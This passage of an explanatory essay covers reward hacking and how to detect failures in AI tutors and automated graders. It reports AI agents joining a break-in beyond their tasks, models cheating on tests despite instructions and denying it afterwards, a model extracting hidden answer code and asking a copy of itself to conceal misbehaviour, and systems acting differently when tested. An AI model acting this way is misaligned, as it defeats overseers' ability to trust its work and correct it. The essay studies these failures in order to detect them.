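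This case seems convincing for a vocabulary trainer, but it is weaker for open-ended tasks and for harm that nobody notices. The program that used cost as a stand-in for illness was already in wide use when Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it was biased. Repairs can also come too late for the next model, as they did with OpenAI's goblins.

### Knowing what people meant and acting on it

The usual reply to Mitchell is that a machine could understand people perfectly and still act against their wishes. According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, goals guide actions and are different from knowledge. A tutor rewarded only for engagement might correctly predict that every teacher would object to its constant encouragement, but it would continue because heeding that prediction earns no reward.

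*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay about an earlier debate, suggests that the two speakers disagreed partly about what "intelligent" means. Russell seemed to call a machine intelligent if it could achieve a wide range of goals, whereas Mitchell's idea of intelligence included something like being helpful. A machine that used up the universe's energy on a trivial task would then be intelligent in Russell's sense but not in Mitchell's, though equally dangerous either way. A reader's comment on the essay compares the machine to a person who knows exactly what their parents wanted for them and chooses something else.

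The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence for this reply. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

Telling a model what people want doesn't always help either. Rogero reproduces results from 2025 in which METR gave a model the same programming task with different instructions. The model gamed the scoring in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The rates are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 runs, and the differences could be chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

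Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the institute then asked the models about what they had done, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. When a model did admit it, it could evidently recognise the problem, at least in hindsight, which supports the distinction between knowing and acting. The other cases remain unexplained, since the model may have misunderstood the rules or training may have taught it to defend its own work.

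The reply is weaker for systems that learn from instructions and human feedback. The reply dates from a time when many researchers expected designers to fix a machine's goal before the machine had learned anything. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* explains that if a machine might suddenly become very capable, waiting until it understood people before giving it a goal would be too dangerous. The goal would have to be something the designers could write down themselves, and the machine's later understanding could not improve it.

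A language model learns in a different order, reading many descriptions of good and bad help before it receives human feedback. A limited number of human judgements can then change its behaviour in many situations, because they only have to pick out concepts it has already learned, such as honesty and politeness. The essay calls this "pointing" at knowledge the system already has.

Suppose the designers of Maya's reading tutor told a language model to help her become a better reader. The model could draw on what it had learned about children and books, and would be less likely to choose the cat story for the twentieth time than a program rewarded only for the share of words she read correctly. In such a system, knowledge of what people mean helps determine the goal.

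The essay predicts only a rough match with what people want, one that may not hold after further learning or in unfamiliar situations.

Rogero summarises two studies that support this caution. In the first, Anthropic trained models that learned to reward hack and then began to misbehave in other ways, including deceiving people. Human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. In the second, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that when human instructions conflicted with what a grading program rewarded, OpenAI's o3 increasingly did what the grader rewarded as training progressed. The effect of human feedback may therefore depend on how much of the later training rewards something else.

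### Whether newer models cheat less

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that gives little support to the hope that better understanding will lead more capable models to game their tasks less.

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

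| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting the gamed attempts as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved some of these tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

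GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

Broader comparisons don't show a consistent trend between capability and cheating. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a coding tool company, in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. He describes a similar pattern in *ImpossibleBench*, with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* found the opposite. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's test runs.

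The studies probably disagree partly because they counted different things. *ImpossibleBench* and the AISI tests looked for broken rules, while *SpecBench* also counted unfinished work, which should become rarer as models improve.

Task difficulty also matters. A model gains less from cheating on the same tasks when it can succeed honestly more often, but people tend to give more capable models harder tasks. Rogero cites evidence that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. A developer could therefore see cheating fall on every old task while it remains just as common in daily use.

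Even a clear fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has already reported incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

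### How serious to expect the flaws to be

Most flaws in everyday use seem to be mild. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding-agent sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken checks on the agent's work. Such behaviour was common, but the group rated only about 2% of sessions as severe. At that rate, a tool with millions of users would still produce many severe cases.

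The damage a flaw does depends largely on where the system operates. If Maya's tutor chooses the wrong story, her teacher can see the mistake and hand her another book. The health-cost program was no cleverer than the tutor, but health systems across the United States used it, and each patient's score looked normal. At Hugging Face, the harm was possible because capable agents could reach another company's computers. Mitchell's objection, even if correct, would not have ruled out either of the last two cases, because neither required a brilliant machine to misunderstand a simple request.

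Unstated conditions and finite data are good reasons to expect some flaws in almost any trained system, and limited budgets help explain why many remain. Whether a particular system will have a grave flaw depends on how hard it searches for high scores, what it has access to and how quickly someone would notice a mistake. These factors are mostly reassuring for a vocabulary trainer. For agents that can run code and reach the internet, the break-in at Hugging Face is a strong reason to expect grave failures unless developers restrict what the agents can do.

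## How can such failures be detected in time?

A check comes in time if it finds a flaw before the flaw causes irreversible harm and before developers build it into their next system. These deadlines can be far apart. A wrong exam mark does little damage until someone acts on it, and a school can correct it. But if a developer has already used that mark to train a new essay grader, correcting the pupil's record won't fix the grader. OpenAI had this problem with its goblins, because its next model was already in training when the company found the cause.

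It makes sense to check for these failures at every stage, because flaws are easier to fix early but harder to spot. Before training, developers can inspect only the reward. After release, they also have records of thousands of users, but by then the flaw has already affected some of them.

### Before training

Designers can test a reward before training any system on it. They deliberately write a few simple programs that behave badly, score them with the reward, and check whether any scores higher than a sensible program. If one does, a system trained on that reward may well learn the same trick.

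Suppose the designers of Maya's reading tutor try this with four ways of choosing stories for fluent nine-year-olds. The figures are invented.

| How the program chooses | Share of words read correctly | Same, counting only new stories |
|---|---|---|
| The cat story every time | 1.00 | 0 |
| A new story for five-year-olds every time | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stories a teacher picked | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Random stories | 0.88 | 0.86 |

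The original reward ranks the cat story above the teacher's choices. Counting only new stories fixes this, but ranks the stories for five-year-olds highest. Without training anything, the designers would learn in an afternoon that their correction is also flawed.

Macina and colleagues discovered only during training that their mathematics tutor could earn reward with empty messages. Running this test beforehand, with a ten-line script that sends empty messages, would probably have revealed the loophole.

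However, someone has to think of the bad behaviour first, and nobody would have written a program that flips Lego bricks. Testing random situations can help a little. The robot arm's designers could have put the brick in a thousand random positions in their simulator and looked at the ones with the highest reward. A brick lying upside down on the table would probably have been among them.

A reward that passes this test can still be hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because the test shows only that a few obvious tricks don't score well.

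### During training

During training, designers can compare the reward with a *held-out measure*, a measure of success that they use only for checking. For a tutoring system, this might be a teacher-written test that the training program has no access to. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls or falls, the system is probably exploiting the reward.

In research on reward hacking, the held-out measure is often the same task with the loophole closed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses this measure after training. During training, it classifies a model as reward hacking if more of its responses exploit the loophole than are correct. It also does so if the share of correct responses drops below about 6%, half its starting level, because the model may then be gaming the monitor, the program that checks for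 exploits.

Comparing the number of correct responses with the number of exploits matters because both can rise at the same time. If a model's correct responses rose from 12% to 25% while its exploits rose from 0% to 30%, a developer who looked only at correct responses would think that training was going well.

Reward hacking can start earlier in one training run than in another, according to the same paper. The researchers therefore repeat each experiment with different random starting values and keep training until the behaviour has settled. A single early check isn't enough, as Wu and Tang's small models showed when they relapsed.

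A held-out measure stops being held out once it is added to the reward. *hacktrace* (2026), which studies how to train a detector of reward hacking in code, describes the same problem for detectors. If training penalises whatever the detector catches, the model changes, and the detector then has to recognise behaviour it may never have seen. The researchers therefore keep measuring how well the detector works as the model changes. They also check that the model still produces honest, correct solutions, because it could avoid the penalty by attempting less.

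### Counting actions and phrases

A simpler check is to count how often the system takes each action or uses each phrase. This is enough to catch a tutor that encourages students on nearly every turn, but detecting changes in rare phrases requires more data. Suppose a chatbot's use of a word triples from 0.04% to 0.12% of answers. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the expected number containing the word rises from 0.4 to 1.2, which is indistinguishable from chance. In 10,000 answers, it rises from 4 to 12, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

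If developers count every word, they don't have to guess in advance which one to look for. Of 10,000 different words that each normally turn up in four answers, about nine would turn up in 12 or more by chance. A person can read a list of that length, and "goblin" would stand out on it. The count would still miss a habit that is worded differently each time, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes.

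*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, considers monitoring features like length and formatting useful for known weaknesses. But it compares chasing such features one after another to "whack-a-mole", and regards this as unsustainable in the long run. A common alternative is to measure with a single number how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour. The survey points out that this measure treats all changes alike, so it can't be used to distinguish better answers from more frequent mentions of goblins.

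The survey also describes *evaluator stress tests*, in which researchers make controlled changes to a model's answers during training. If an answer earns more reward after they pad it with empty sentences, the scorer is rewarding length. These tests can expose a weakness in the scorer before the model has learned to exploit it, but again a person has to choose the changes.

### Before release

After training, developers can test the system on simulated students or other simulated users. These tests harm nobody and help find failures that only appear after many turns.

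The same people often design both the tutor and the simulated students used to test it, so both can rest on the same wrong assumption. If the designers assume that a student who is lost will say so, their simulated students will always speak up, and a tutor that merely asks "Does that make sense?" after every explanation will pass the test. Many real children would nod even when they were lost. Hallmark's simulated students had the same kind of defect, since they never forgot anything.

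Independent testers may bring different assumptions. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes a test by Mei Tan and Lena Phalen, two doctoral researchers at Stanford. They asked four language models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, first without any information about the writers. They then added randomly chosen descriptions, such as the writer's race, gender or level of achievement, and asked again.

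The models commented differently on the same essays depending on how the writer was described. In one case, a supposedly high-achieving student was advised to address counterarguments, while a supposedly struggling one got spelling corrections and a clearer version of one sentence. The models were also more likely to urge writers described as students of colour to "polish" their work. Each comment looks reasonable on its own, so a teacher reading one pupil's feedback would have no reason to object. The teacher would have to compare comments on the same essay under different descriptions to see that the model gave some writers less to think about because of who they supposedly were.

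Some of the differences may be defensible, since a beginner in English may need help with spelling first. The study left out the newest models, but the method takes little effort and works on any of them, because testers only have to change one detail and ask again.

### How many checks are enough

Testers also need to know how many cases to look at. Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases and the testers check $n$ cases at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is

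$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, they need this to be 0.05, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Testers need about 300 checks to be fairly sure of catching a failure that happens once in 100 cases, and about three million for one that happens once in a million. If they find nothing wrong in 300 cases, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

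The rule assumes that the cases are independent. If all the failures come from one faulty batch, checking thousands of cases from another batch will find none of them. The rule also assumes that the testers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, they need twice as many checks.

No team can read three million conversations before a release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures too rare to turn up in a test. The method relies on the fact that a language model's replies to the same question vary. The model may give a harmless reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time, so each question has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet.

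The researchers estimate this probability for every test question. In most of their experiments they picked a particular harmful reply and had the model calculate how likely it was to write it, which is much faster than waiting for the reply to appear. They then look at the riskiest questions. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. In their data, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

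where $c$ and $k$ come from fitting the formula to the ten riskiest test questions. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions thus multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor.

In the following invented example, the developers have tested 1,000 questions. The first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of questions $n$ | $-\ln Q(n)$ | $Q(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
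| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |

The values in the second column fall by a quarter at each step. Among 100,000 questions, the developers should expect one to produce the bad reply about once in 50 attempts, although the riskiest questions in their test did so only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 questions, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to decide whether a failure deserves attention before release. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72%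 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the same data.

A model can also fail when no single question is especially risky. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

The method has two main limits. Jones and colleagues drew their test questions and their later questions from the same source, so the results provide little evidence about users who ask for different things or adapt to the model's refusals. Developers also have to specify in advance which behaviour to forecast. They could estimate how often a tutor will confirm a particular misconception, but not how often it will do something nobody has thought of.

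### Systems that behave differently when tested

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in use as it does under testing. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an online essay, calls one exception the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping while winning the Tour de France seven times. If developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people or at working out when it would be caught.

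The essay's King Lear problem is that a system may behave well only while people can still correct it, just as Lear's daughters behaved well only until he gave them his kingdom. Nobody can safely test for this by giving the system real power.

Even a simple system can behave differently in a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did it with ordinary software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test. A tutoring program could do it by accident if simulated students always answered within two seconds, because it might learn one policy for fast answers and another for slow ones. In that case, developers can make the test look more like ordinary use. This is harder with a capable language model, which may detect details that its testers overlooked. The essay suggests random audits and research into what happens inside a model, but both are partial answers. The 3/p rule gives no protection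 here, since even a million tests without a failure prove little about a system that can detect when it is being tested.

### Searching the records of a system in use

After release, developers can also search users' behaviour for signs of failure. Pelánek and Effenberger help to develop Umíme, a practice platform that a tenth of Czech schools use. It has about a hundred thousand exercises, too many for anyone to keep rereading, but developers can use students' answers to find the ones that need checking.

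One way to detect such failures is to search for exercises where the most common rejected answer is more common than the accepted one. Suppose 48% of students type ".5" but the program accepts only "0.5", which 41% type. The program is probably rejecting a correct answer because its marking key is too narrow. An exercise found this way is not necessarily faulty, because a good question may expose a misconception that most students share, but its wording is still worth rechecking.

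Faults like this can affect many pupils. The Texas Tribune reports that scores rose on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, or roughly 27,000, after experts in Texas reviewed answers to state exam questions in which pupils type a number, word or phrase. The state's automated essay grader had not marked any of these answers. If the marking keys lacked some valid answers, a search for common rejected answers could have pointed to the problem.

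Developers can also search for exercises that are unexpectedly hard. In a set on turning fractions into percentages, Pelánek and Effenberger found 24/30 and 6/8 among fractions like 3/4 and 3/100. A pupil who knows that 4/5 is 80% may still fail on 24/30, because the exercise also requires simplifying the fraction. A teacher reading the set might easily miss this, but the failure rate makes it obvious. The developers can remove the two fractions or move them to a separate set that follows some practice in simplifying.

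Their most interesting example is a platform that adapts its exercises to each student. Its estimates of students' skill should have changed gradually, but on one topic they jumped. Researchers investigated and found that students were using wrong methods that happened to work on many exercises in a row. The algorithm kept choosing such exercises, so it strengthened the students' mistakes while recording success. Making the algorithm adapt less on that topic solved the problem. The odd pattern in the estimates led the researchers to the wrong methods even though nobody had written a search for them.

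Survival curves, which show how many students reach each exercise, are useful when students leave. If 900 of 1,000 students reach the fourth exercise and only 540 reach the fifth, something is probably wrong with the fourth. A sharp drop after the first exercise more often means the page is hard to use.

Pelánek and Effenberger say that developers can often write such a search within a few hours and find real defects with it. But they concede that nobody has measured how many defects these searches miss. Developers fix defects as soon as they find them, so there is no collection of known defects to test the searches on. Pelánek and Effenberger suggest planting artificial ones. If a search finds 40 of 50 planted defects, it probably catches about 80% of defects of that kind. If it also finds 20 real ones, there are probably about 25 in all, including five it missed. This works only if the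 planted defects are about as hard to find as the real ones.

### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, an automated grader in Massachusetts gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's MCAS school tests. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, an article on Boston.com, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

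The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue and has not said more about the cause. There is no evidence that the grader was gaming a faulty objective. Even an ordinary malfunction is a good test of the checks, because they have to catch failures whatever the cause.

The error rate was about 1 in 536, so by the 3/p rule about 1,600 random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong score. The state planned far more checks. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains that human scorers also score 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8, and all of those in grade 10. A random 10% of 750,000 essays would contain about 140 wrong scores, but it was a teacher who raised the alarm.

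One possible reason is that people usually judge automated graders by how well they agree with human scorers on average. In a memo on an early trial, Massachusetts DESE (2019) called the results promising because of "very high rates of agreement and consistency" between the program and experts. Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts tests, and its Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes the grader in more detail. On roughly 290 essays per question, the grader had to match human scores about as well as two people match each other.

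Averages hide rare errors because even human scorers often disagree with each other. On short reading answers in the same tests, two human scorers gave exactly the same score only 57–61% of the time. Suppose the grader and a human agree exactly on 60% of essays. They would then disagree on about 30,000 of the 75,000 essays in a random 10% sample, even when nothing is wrong. The 140 faulty scores would add at most 84 disagreements, since the two would have disagreed on the other 56 anyway, so agreement would fall only from 60% to 59.9%. Even if every faulty score were six points too low, the average score would fall by only 0.01 points.

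A list of the largest disagreements would work better. Two competent scorers rarely differ by six points out of seven, so the essay that received a zero would have stood out. The other two essays from Lowell would have been harder to spot this way, because differences of one or two points are common.

The human scorers may also never have seen the faulty scores. According to Rhode Island, the program sent people the 10% of essays it scored with the least confidence, and there were no pairs of human and machine scores to compare. If Massachusetts chose its essays in the same way, an essay that the program scored zero with high confidence would not have reached a human scorer. The Massachusetts department describes the human score as a check on the program's, so its procedure may differ. It is not public whether the re-reading included any of the 1,400 essays.

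The Lowell teacher had the advantage of knowing the pupils. There were also many teachers. If each of 1,400 wrong scores had only a 1% chance of prompting a complaint, the chance of at least one complaint would still be over 99.99%.

Teachers can catch scoring failures in time only if they see the essays while the scores can still be corrected. Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts every year and gives them a "discrepancy period" in which to report problems. Slides for districts from the testing contractor, Cognia (2025), indicate that the early results included about half of the essays in grades 3 to 8. Largely because of the discrepancy period, the state resolved the problem in early August, before families usually get their full reports in the autumn.

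### Relying on complaints

Complaints are an uneven way of finding errors. In Texas, a program marks much of the pupils' writing. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that schools requested new scores for 64,489 reading tests in spring 2026. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores. Two years earlier, the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* had reported that automated scoring met all its performance criteria on a random sample. Both findings can be true, because the reviews changed fewer than 0.5% of all written answers.

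Schools were good at picking out doubtful scores. Dallas sent in more than 5,100 tests for rescoring, and 34% came back with a higher score. But schools had reason to look only for scores that were too low, and mainly for pupils close to the next performance level, whose results could improve a school's rating. They also had to pay \$50 for each test whose score did not change. Errors in a pupil's favour, or far from the next level, would mostly have gone unreported.

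The corrections also don't show that the program was worse than people. Human scorers had given 42% of the scores that later rose, although KSAT reports that they reviewed only about a quarter of the exams. This may be because the program passes difficult answers to them. Some of the increases may also reflect a difference of opinion rather than a clear mistake in the first score.

A more systematic check is to mark the same answers again later. Donoghue and Sgammato, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe how testing organisations do this to see whether human scorers have become stricter or more lenient. It should work even better with a program that always gives the same essay the same score, because any change then means something has gone wrong. If an operator ran 1,600 old essays through the grader every morning, a fault that affected them at the Massachusetts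 rate would show up with 95% probability, and ordinary disagreement between scorers could not hide it. The check would miss a fault that affected only newly uploaded essays.

Such routines are easy to neglect once a system seems reliable. David DeMatthews, a professor of education at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle for *Making the Grade* that his worry about AI scoring over the years is that "people stop checking."

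### Harm that builds up slowly

Checking individual scores or replies can't reveal some of the harms that matter most in education. Pelánek and Effenberger point out that the effects of bad teaching may appear much later and somewhere else. A pupil who finds the exercises dull may keep doing them because they are homework, and so look diligent in the program's records, but then avoid mathematics when it becomes optional.

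Scores within the program can even fall when teaching improves, because difficulties that help students learn may lower scores at first. Developers therefore need to test students later, outside the program, and compare them with similar students who learned in another way. They would need about 700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the benefit in the Taipei programming course.

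If the delayed test comes a year later, its result will come too late to help the students who took part. Developers can still limit the damage by giving a new version to only some students at first, and by waiting for the result before training the next version on its records.
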